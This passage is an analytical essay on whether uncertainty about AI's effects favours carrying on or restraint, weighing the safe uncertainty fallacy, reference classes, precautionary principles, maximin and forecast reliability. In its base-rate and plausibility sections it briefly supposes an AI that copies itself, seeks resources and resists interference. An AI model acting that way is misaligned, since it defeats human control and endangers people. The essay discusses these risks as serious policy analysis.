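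According to Fortune (2026), Cowen told a conference in New York that AI will not bring mass unemployment but will change most jobs. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a description of a Cowen keynote, according to which AI will raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year because of human bottlenecks. Over 20 years, the faster rate would make an economy about 10% larger than the slower one. Later that summer, Cowen wrote in a column for The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI.

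These statements don't plainly contradict the 2023 post, which allowed that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. But someone who expects AI to add half a percentage point to growth is not agnostic about its effects. He thinks bottlenecks make a superintelligence unlikely to transform the economy within a few years. That is a better basis for discussion than agnosticism, because economists can check how much bottlenecks have slowed other technologies.

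Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has also been asking people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias answered that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. Such advice is consistent with fearing AI, because people who expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes lethal should expect chipmakers to do well in the meantime, and no investment pays out after human extinction. Share prices can therefore help test forecasts of AI progress, but they are a poor test of whether AI will eventually kill everyone.

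### The safe uncertainty fallacy

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen's 2023 post. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander thought people had made the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive, concluding that it must be far off because they had no idea when it would come. By 2023 he thought GPT-4 "sort of qualifies" as an AGI.

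To show the flaw in this reasoning, he imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

Alexander said he had trouble working out the strongest version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three. In one, people should treat the chance of a disaster as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander compared this to how doctors responded early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In his account, they saw no studies on whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

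Cowen acknowledged some existential risk from AI, calling it a "distant possibility", and his later demand for a more convincing case is about who has to supply the evidence. A regulator might reasonably make the same demand before banning a product. But how much evidence someone needs before acting depends on what happens if they are wrong, and we can't settle that by saying the future is unknown.

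Alexander's quotations also left out important parts of the post, including the passage about the plane, the claim that stability is ending anyway, and the list of benefits. Cowen's full argument was that nobody can foresee the outcome, that standing still is impossible, and that AI offers large gains. Alexander's objection is a good answer to anyone who argues from uncertainty alone, but it doesn't address Cowen's claims about the alternatives.

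### Counting possibilities

Alexander's next version takes up Cowen's remark that every specific future is a distant possibility. If human extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, its chance might seem to be 1%. Alexander applied this to the starship. The aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or colonise Venus, or they might have died long ago. Thinking of a hundred such stories would bring the chance that they kill us down to 1%, and thinking of another hundred would halve it, even though inventing stories doesn't make us any safer.

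Another problem with this reasoning is that it treats extinction as one specific future, when many different futures could end in extinction. Suppose there are a thousand detailed scenarios, each with a 0.1% chance. If 200 of them end in extinction, the chance of extinction is 20%, even though each scenario is very unlikely. Cowen may be right that every specific future is a distant possibility, but we can't infer from this how many of them end badly.

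The calculation that gives 1% relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works well for dice, because their symmetry gives us a reason to treat the six faces alike. In other cases, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. This is called the partition problem.

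In the bet on economic growth, for example, the same ignorance can give very different probabilities depending on how we measure growth. Suppose someone knows only that the highest annual growth rate will be between 2% and 100%. If all rates in that range are equally likely, the chance of at least 15% is 85/98, or about 87%. But we can also measure growth by how long the economy would take to double at that rate, which is about 35 years at 2%, about five years at 15%, and one year at 100%. If all doubling times between one and 35 years are equally likely, the chance of reaching at least 15%, and so doubling in about five years or less, is 4/34, or about 12%.

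Alexander's own rule has this problem. He wrote that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone with a different estimate has to argue for it. Suppose we were totally uncertain about each of three statements about the coming century: AI causes human extinction, AI makes people much better off, and AI does neither. Under the rule, their probabilities would add up to 150%, but the total can't be more than 100% because at most one of the statements can be true.

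Alexander could answer that we aren't totally uncertain about these statements, because we know that they exclude one another. That is a fair defence of the rule for nonsense words, about which we know nothing, but it means the rule doesn't apply to AI. We could give extinction 50% by dividing the future into extinction and survival, or a third by using the three statements above, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either division.

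Alexander does not get his own estimate from this rule. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and said he had thought about the question a lot. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has also put it at one in five. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write *AI as Normal Technology*, consider all such numbers too unreliable to inform policy. Whether or not they are right, Alexander's main criticism stands. Complete ignorance doesn't justify a low probability of disaster, though it doesn't justify 50% either.

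### Inventions or successor species?

The remaining version of Cowen's argument is that the base rate of human extinction is very low, and the arguments about AI are too uncertain to move us far from it. This version is more promising because it starts from evidence, but it is hard to choose the right reference class.

Alexander imagined someone saying that there have been about a hundred major inventions since farming began and that none of them killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. He then wrote that on about a dozen occasions one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as when *Homo habilis* led to *Homo erectus*, and that each time the new species wiped out the old. That makes the base rate about 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander argued that choosing between reference classes requires an argument,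 and that Cowen hadn't given one.

The record of inventions is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of a hundred inventions had carried a 1% risk of ending humanity, there would still have been a 37% chance of surviving them all. Even at 3% each, the chance would have been about 5%. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back, so any record people can examine is a record of survival.

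The record of species has problems too. The dozen cases all come from one branch of the family tree, so they aren't independent. An old species may also have gradually turned into the new one, without any killing. Neanderthals did die out as a separate group, but they interbred with our ancestors, and many people today carry some of their genes.

Combining the two classes doesn't help much. If you accept Alexander's rates of 0% for inventions and 100% for successor species, and think there is a 20% chance that AI belongs with the species, your estimate of the chance of extinction is also 20%. With these rates, the estimate is just your opinion about which class AI belongs to, and the historical records add nothing to it.

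It is more useful to ask what caused the outcomes in each class and whether AI shares those causes. A printing press has no plans, and people can stop using it, whereas a new species competes with the old one for food and territory and multiplies whether or not people want it to. AI systems resemble inventions because companies make them and people own the machines they run on. But they can also plan and act, and an AI that could copy itself and obtain its own resources would be more like a competing species. We therefore can't use a base rate to avoid asking whether anyone will build such an AI and what goals it would have.

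### The best case for carrying on

Cowen's argument is stronger without the claim that no one can foresee AI's effects. It would then be that new technologies have on the whole made people much better off, often in ways nobody foresaw, and that people would have lost a great deal by giving them up. On this argument, people should go ahead with AI unless someone can show why it is different.

The economist Noah Smith makes a similar case on Noahpinion, pointing out that people can imagine many technologies causing catastrophes that no one foresaw. Synthetic biology might kill us all, and video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children. Even literacy and lower child mortality may have set humanity on a slow decline. Smith thinks a species so afraid of existential risk that it never invented anything new would probably be making a mistake.

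One argument for carrying on is that AI will be good for people because earlier technologies were. This is a serious argument, and the evidence for it is much better than for any detailed story about the next century. Vaccines, electricity and fertiliser have saved or improved billions of lives, and a society that had demanded proof of safety before adopting each of them might have waited a very long time. But the argument is a prediction, so nobody can consistently defend it while also holding that the effects of AI are unforeseeable.

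Popper would have objected to predicting AI's effects from the history of technology, for the same reason that he objected to Marx. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he wrote that observing one unique process can't help us foresee how it will develop. Someone who had carefully watched one caterpillar grow, and had never seen another, would not expect it to turn into a butterfly. The history of human technology is also a single process, so if we can't use it to predict disaster for that reason, we can't use it to predict continued benefit either.

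Popper's objection is probably too strong, since a long run of good results is some evidence about the next one. But it is better evidence about a technology's usual effect than about its worst possible effect. The record also includes mistakes that people could correct. Countries put lead in petrol for decades, for example, and then banned it when the harm became clear. A technology that killed everyone would leave no one to correct the mistake, so the benefits of technologies whose harms could be corrected don't show that we should accept this risk.

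We also have to predict what we would lose by stopping. Cowen said that AI could help with other existential risks, and this might be a reason to build it even if it is dangerous. Suppose that without advanced AI, humanity has a 5% chance of extinction this century from pandemics, war and other causes, and that AI would halve this. If AI itself adds an independent risk of 1%, the total falls to about 3.5%, and building it makes us safer. If AI adds 4%, the total rises to about 6.4%. To tell which case we are in, we need at least a rough estimate of the risk from AI, which a radical agnostic says no one can give.

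Another response to uncertainty is to try to reduce it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety in 2026 because he did not know how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) argues that many people should be studying the question because so much is at stake. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Cowen's support for alignment research suggests that he would accept the value of the work, though perhaps not the number. Gowers's figure also depends on a forecast that the research would make AI safer rather than help companies build more powerful systems sooner.

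## If no one can foresee the effects of AI, is that a reason for restraint?

Cowen treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to go ahead, but others treat it as a reason to slow down or stop. One of them is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. As Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he thinks the results of building it might be very good or very bad, and objects that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

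People sometimes accept gambles, such as a dangerous operation for a fatal illness. Whether they should depends on the odds, the stakes, and what will happen to them if they refuse.

### From unpredictability to a pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. The letter objects to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear without anyone planning them. It proposes that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write safety rules that make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and that outside experts check whether developers follow them. It also calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not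 agree quickly.

The letter points out that society has paused other technologies, including human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it. But critics of gain-of-function research feared a specific harm, that a virus would escape. That pause is therefore a precedent for acting on a foreseeable danger, which is easier to justify than acting on ignorance.

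Yampolskiy signed the letter and now wants a permanent ban, but he did not call for a halt in the 2019 paper where he set out his proof of unpredictability. The proof is compatible with both positions, so the case for a ban needs a further premise, such as his belief that the chance of extinction is above 99%.

The 2019 paper quotes a legal argument for acting in advance. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee thought unpredictability would weaken the law's power to deter harm. If a company can't foresee what its system will do, it won't know what to avoid, even under the threat of a lawsuit, and if the damage is large enough, the company won't be able to pay the victims. This is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, although governments could also respond by requiring companies to carry insurance.

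Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, and would treat their argument that nobody can prove a highly intelligent AI safe as a decisive reason not to deploy artificial general intelligence if it survives scrutiny, even without a formal proof. In their view, deploying a system that turns out to be harmless is still unsafe if nobody knew that beforehand. If the argument holds, safety researchers would have to work on preventing artificial general intelligence, by distinguishing dangerous research from harmless research and finding ways to suppress the dangerous kind. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are encouraged that governments have greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

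### AI as a complex system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make a more moderate case for restraint in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that AI is a complex system, one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to work out from the parts. Other examples are cities, financial markets and insect colonies.

Kolt and colleagues cite the way language models improve as evidence. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in training falls along a smooth curve, but the curve doesn't show which tasks the model will learn. GPT-3 was built much like earlier models but was larger, and it turned out that it could learn a new task from a few examples. They also expect faults to spread, because many products rely on the same few models. If those products are connected to infrastructure, one failure could cause others, as when a power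 cut brings down internet connections, which causes more power cuts.

They make three proposals:

1. Regulators should have the resources to act early and on a large scale. Lockdowns work best before a virus has spread widely, which is also when officials know least about it. The case for strong action can therefore get weaker as the evidence improves.
2. Rules should change as regulators learn more. Broad standards may work better than detailed rules that try to anticipate every case.
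3. Regulators should accept less evidence before acting on risks that can spread quickly. If testers find signs of a dangerous ability halfway through their work, regulators may need to tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results.

The proposal to accept less evidence rests on a comparison between waiting and acting early. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, the losses from delay multiply, while the losses from acting early often just add up. Suppose a fault starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every week. After ten weeks, 1,024 systems are affected. If an extra safety check costs the same amount each week, its total cost after ten weeks is only ten times its cost after one.

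This is a strong argument for extra safety checks but a weaker one for a ban. The benefits of a technology can compound too, for example when a new drug makes it easier to find the next one, so the benefits lost by blocking it may also multiply. Regulators also need a reason to think that a fault would keep spreading rather than die out. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists didn't know how many people would die, but they knew a lot about how respiratory viruses spread. Kolt and colleagues accept that regulators would have to judge how closely AI systems are connected to others, and they leave the exact thresholds to future work.

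The proposal for flexible rules also has a drawback, because rules that officials can easily tighten are often easy to drop. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was flexible in the sense that any president could change it, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The precautionary principle

Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Its weak and strong forms support very different policies.

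The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, it would rule out the reasoning that Alexander called the safe uncertainty fallacy. But it doesn't specify which measures to take or how much to spend. Cowen could accept it and still support both rapid development and alignment research.

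Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists said that an activity's proponents, rather than the public, should bear this burden. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same rule to developers of advanced AI.

How much a strong form forbids depends on the standard of proof. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe enough to sell, and they can do so with clinical trials, even though trials may miss rare side effects. If a law required AI developers to prove that their systems could never do harm, and Yampolskiy is right that "100% safe AI" is impossible, the law would amount to a permanent ban. The open letter's phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials, in which juries convict people without being certain.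 Developers might be able to meet that standard, although the letter does not explain how anyone would recognise a reasonable doubt about a system unlike any before it.

### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, so it may appeal to people who think nobody can give reliable probabilities for AI. The following example uses invented numbers, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes for humanity.

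| Policy | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | 40 | 0 |

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it favours restricting, whose worst outcome is 0, over proceeding, whose worst outcome is −1,000. It would still favour restricting if benign AI were worth a million instead of 100.

This makes maximin a poor rule for daily life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who can either take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so someone following maximin would take the dull job.

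The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is still reasonable under certain conditions, most of which he adapted from John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

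Harsanyi's traveller knows that planes rarely crash and cares a lot about getting the better job, so Gardiner's conditions don't hold for him. They hold only in part for AI. Nearly everyone regards human extinction as unacceptable, and many people on both sides of the debate doubt that anyone has reliable probabilities. But people probably care a lot about the possible gains, as a parent would about a cure for their child's incurable disease.

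Someone willing to use probabilities can compare the policies by their average results. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, proceeding is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average, and restricting is worth 40(1 − *p*). Restricting is better if *p* is above 60/1,060, or about 5.7%.

Even if no one can put an exact number on the risk, we may therefore be able to choose, provided we can tell whether the chance of danger is above or below 5.7%. We should restrict if we are confident only that the chance is somewhere between 10% and 50%, and proceed if we are confident that it is below 2%. A range from 1% to 30% would not settle the choice, because it extends to both sides of the threshold.

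The threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If we change the disaster's value from −1,000 to −10,000, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and if we change the value to −100, the threshold rises to 37.5%. So people who agree on the odds can still disagree about the policy because they differ on how bad the disaster would be.

### A disaster that AI would have prevented

Cowen thought that AI might help with other existential risks. So we can add a third possibility to the example, in which another disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, will happen unless people have advanced AI to prevent it.

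| Policy | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | AI would prevent another disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Restrict | 40 | 0 | −1,000 |

Now the worst outcome is −1,000 under both policies, so maximin does not favour either. It would favour proceeding if the pandemic were slightly worse than the AI disaster, and restricting if the pandemic were slightly less bad, regardless of which disaster was more likely.

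Comparing the second-worst outcomes would break the tie, but the result depends on how we describe the possibilities, which is the partition problem again. As the table stands, the second-worst outcomes are 100 for proceeding and 0 for restricting, which favors proceeding. If we split "AI is dangerous" into two columns, one for accidents and one for deliberate misuse, with the same numbers in each, the second-worst outcome of proceeding becomes −1,000, which favors restricting.

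Comparing averages still works, but it requires a second probability, *r*, the chance of a disaster that only AI would prevent. Restricting is then better when *p* is greater than (60 + 1,040*r*)/1,060. If *r* rises from zero to 5%, this threshold rises from 5.7% to 10.6%.

A general objection to precaution is that restraint has unforeseeable effects too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including regulation, because each carries some risk. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed its nuclear power stations earlier than planned. It avoided some risk of an accident, but it also burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people.

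Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Sunstein argues that Knightian uncertainty is real and that regulators have to allow for it. Sunstein understands why regulators who can't assign probabilities would be tempted to eliminate the worst case. But he sees serious problems if doing so costs a lot, gives up large benefits, or creates new risks that are just as uncertain. A long ban on advanced AI might do all three.

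The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank in Washington, made this kind of objection to the bill that Cerón Uribe endorsed. It predicted that a ban would deprive Americans of tangible benefits and give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. Even if the effects of AI are too unpredictable for ITIF to know this, the prediction works as an objection to maximin as long as the outcome it describes is possible and bad enough.

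Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise that restrictions could have serious drawbacks. They point out that stricter rules give people more reason to get around them. They also think that personal computers in 2035 may be as powerful as the supercomputers of the early 2020s. Governments might then have to limit the power of home computers, monitor how people use them, or require controls built into the hardware. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find none of these options appealing and say they are not calling for a global surveillance state. They want researchers to look for ways of controlling AI that restrict freedom as little as possible.

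### Mistakes that people can undo

Supporters of restraint can reply that if a ban turns out to be unnecessary, a government can lift it, but nobody can undo human extinction. When people don't know which policy is right, they have good reason to prefer the one that lets them change course later.

This reply is persuasive if people would discover the mistake in time. In the third column of the table, restricting AI is also a mistake that nobody can undo once the pandemic has begun. To avoid that outcome, people would have to see the danger coming, lift the ban, and build the AI they need in time. The reply therefore relies on predictions of how much warning they would get and how long the work would take.

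Some of the harm from a temporary ban is also permanent. Suppose AI would have led to a cure for a disease that kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria does, and a ban delays the cure by two years. About 1.2 million people die whom the cure might have saved. This is a terrible loss, but it is far smaller than extinction, and the survivors can still change the policy. A ban that nobody could ever lift, however, might deprive humanity of much of its future, and that permanent loss would also count as an existential catastrophe.

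Many steps in developing AI are reversible. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone may have a copy, and the company can't get every copy back. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for restricting particular steps than for restricting AI in general, and it fits well with policies that proceed in stages.

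### Waiting for information

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that delaying an irreversible decision can be worthwhile even if going ahead looks better on average. They had in mind projects that would destroy a natural area. If people wait and learn before building that the area is more valuable than they thought, they can still save it.

To apply this to the first table, suppose the chance that AI is dangerous is 2%. Proceeding at once is worth 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 78 on average, while restricting permanently is worth 39.2. Now suppose people wait a few years, which lowers the value of benign AI from 100 to 90, and research during those years shows whether AI is dangerous. They proceed if it is benign and restrict if it is not, so waiting is worth 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 0 = 88.2 on average.

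But if the research reveals nothing and they proceed, the result is worth 0.98 × 90 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 68.2, which is less than if they had not waited. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the research has more than a 49% chance of settling the question. People therefore don't need to predict what the research will find to decide whether to wait, but they do need to predict how much they will learn from it.

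The case for a pause depends on whether AI is unpredictable in practice or in principle. If it is unpredictable only in practice, better theories and tests may help, and the Future of Life Institute's letter was right to give the laboratories work to do during the pause, although six months may not have been enough. If AI is unpredictable in principle, waiting will not make a forecast possible. Someone who believes this can't defend a temporary pause as a chance to find out whether AI is safe, and has to argue for a lasting ban instead. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument points towards such a ban, but they admit that their premises may be wrong, and a temporary pause would also be useful as time to examine them.

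Waiting may also prevent people from learning. Developers can't collect evidence from systems they haven't built, which matters if Kraus is right that they can learn about each generation of AI from the one before. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that they can't learn much this way, developers would lose little useful evidence by pausing, but people would also have fewer ways to find out when it would be safe to resume.

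The philosopher David Collingridge described a similar problem in 1980. People can easily change a new technology but don't know what its effects will be, and by the time they know, it is hard to change. Kolt and colleagues see the same problem with AI, so they want regulators to act on incomplete evidence. A pause avoids the problem only to the extent that people can learn about a technology without using it.

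### Which disasters should count?

Gardiner required the outcomes under consideration to be realistic because otherwise anyone could use an imaginary disaster to decide policy. Suppose someone suggests that aliens will destroy any civilisation that has not built advanced AI. If we have to take this suggestion seriously, restricting AI has a catastrophic worst case, and maximin no longer clearly favours restriction.

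Comparing averages doesn't solve this problem if the imaginary disaster is bad enough. If we change the −1,000 in the first table to minus one billion, we should restrict AI even if the chance of danger is only one in 16 million. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to tell a real risk from an invented one.

A plausibility threshold would exclude the aliens. We might consider only disasters that have happened before, or that someone can explain by a mechanism that fits what we know about the world. Insisting on a precedent would also exclude every new kind of danger, including a takeover by AI. But the takeover would probably count if we required only a believable mechanism, because a capable AI with ambitious goals would have reason to seek resources and resist interference.

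But then we would probably have to include the disaster in the third column too. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and AI might plausibly help to stop one, though it is doubtful that only advanced AI would be enough. If we think a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop is much less likely than an AI takeover, we can set the threshold between the two probabilities, and maximin will favour restricting again. But this requires us to compare the probabilities at least roughly, and maximin was attractive because it didn't require any probabilities.

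A threshold also can't help with disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams of writers regularly invent detailed scenarios of AI catastrophe, and that separate teams of insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage. They expect this to reduce both complacency and overreaction, since some frightening scenarios will look much less likely once someone has to spell out the steps.

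The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. Insurers can attempt this because they know which buildings they cover near that corner and have records of what explosions do. They would have similar information about an AI system that shuts down a hospital's computers. They could also be given a scenario in which a superintelligence takes over the world, but they would have very little information for estimating its odds.

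## Should estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe guide policy?

Many AI researchers give odds for an AI catastrophe anyway, and in September 2026 their estimates reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but the public took it as a safety warning, because almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from a plane or a nuclear reactor.

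In an essay published on AI as Normal Technology in July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. Their argument, which they call "empirical", is that current estimates are extremely unreliable and lack justification, though in theory this could change. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability, so their claim is that the risk is unpredictable in practice.

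They also limit the objection to public policy. They write that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and that someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them to anyone. But a government that restricts what people may do has to explain why. If its reason is a probability, it has to be able to explain where the probability came from.

### Where the numbers could come from

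Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses, which is good enough for setting a premium. People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction from AI using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that this is a matter of degree, since choosing which past cases to use always takes judgment. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has pointed out that Greece's possible exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much less like any past case than Greece's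 exit would have been.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to destroy farming. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power an artificial general intelligence would need by assuming it would be about as much as a human brain needs. Even if they are right, their method does not address whether people could control such a system.

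Extrapolation can also fail when there is plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, which found that attacks became steadily less likely as the number of deaths increased. Extending this trend to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. Over those seven, an error of 0.5 in the trend's exponent would change the answer by a factor of about 3,000.

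Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

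How researchers ask the question can matter even more than whom they ask. titotal describes a survey in which members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the two answers is wrong by a factor of more than 700. The result shows that a precise-looking median can depend mostly on the wording of the question, but it does not show that experts' estimates are equally fragile, because these people were not experts.

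Averaging people's estimates does not remove the problem. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, an average helps little if the forecasters share the same biases. The result also depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 12% and 0.12% is about 6%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.2%. In the earlier example, where restricting AI was the better policy above a risk of 5.7%, the ordinary average would favor restriction and the geometric mean would not.

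### Testing forecasters on rare events

If we can't check a forecaster's reasons, we might still trust her because she has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that this can't work for very unlikely events.

Forecaster F knows the exact probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a number below 1%, so for an event with a chance of one in a million, G's forecast is 1%. The true probabilities lie evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would we need to see this in their scores? Narayanan and Kapoor put the answer at about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. For the logarithmic score, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

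1. F and G differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and these make up 1% of all events.
2. On those events, G's score is worse than F's by 0.0025 on average. Over all events, G's average disadvantage is a hundredth of that, or 0.000025.
3. Scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of *N* scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
4. This falls to 0.000025 only when *N* reaches 160 million.

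With the Brier score, G's average disadvantage is only about one part in three million, so it takes far more forecasts to detect.

These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events. One may happen to get harder questions, and this luck hides the small difference in skill. Tournaments can instead give everyone the same questions. We can then compare F and G question by question, and their scores are identical on the 99% of questions where they give the same probability.

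On the remaining questions, the difference in logarithmic score has a mean of 0.0025 and a variance of about 0.0025. For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the mean must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference. That takes 1.645² × 0.0025/0.0025² questions, or about 1,100. If only one question in a hundred concerns such an unlikely event, it takes a hundred times as many.

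| What F and G forecast | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, with chances from 0 to 100% | About 100 million | About a trillion |
| The same events, with chances from 0 to 100% | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same events, all with chances below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The figures for the same events are approximate, because only five or six of 1,100 such events would be likely to happen, and one more or fewer would noticeably change the scores. They still make a practical difference. The US intelligence tournaments asked about 500 questions in four years. At that rate, asking 110,000 questions would take almost 900 years, while asking 1,100 would take about nine. Organisers could test forecasters on rare events by asking mostly about rare events.

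Large exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand independent events whose real chance is one in a million. By her estimates, about ten should happen, and the chance that none will is about 0.004%. If none does, that is good evidence that her estimates are too high. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call a forecaster's habit of overestimating such risks "empirically undetectable".

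However, their point about reference classes still holds after this correction. A forecaster who does well on a thousand questions about rare floods, coups and bank failures has shown skill only with those kinds of events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe this prediction, because we have no reason to think that skill with elections carries over to aliens. We can't test forecasters on AI takeovers the way we test them on elections, because we don't have many events that resemble an AI takeover.

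Some researchers try to avoid the long wait for results by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. This has worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But it works only if people who think harder get closer to the truth and have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI. Forecasters have little evidence to reason from, and they can now look up the medians from the last tournament and stay close to them.

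### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps heavily with groups that worry about existential risk.

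These are fair reasons for suspicion, but other biases could make estimates too low. titotal mentions that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present and to avoid information that would distress them. People who work for AI companies also have a financial reason to believe their products are safe. Without results to compare the estimates with, we can't tell which set of biases is stronger.

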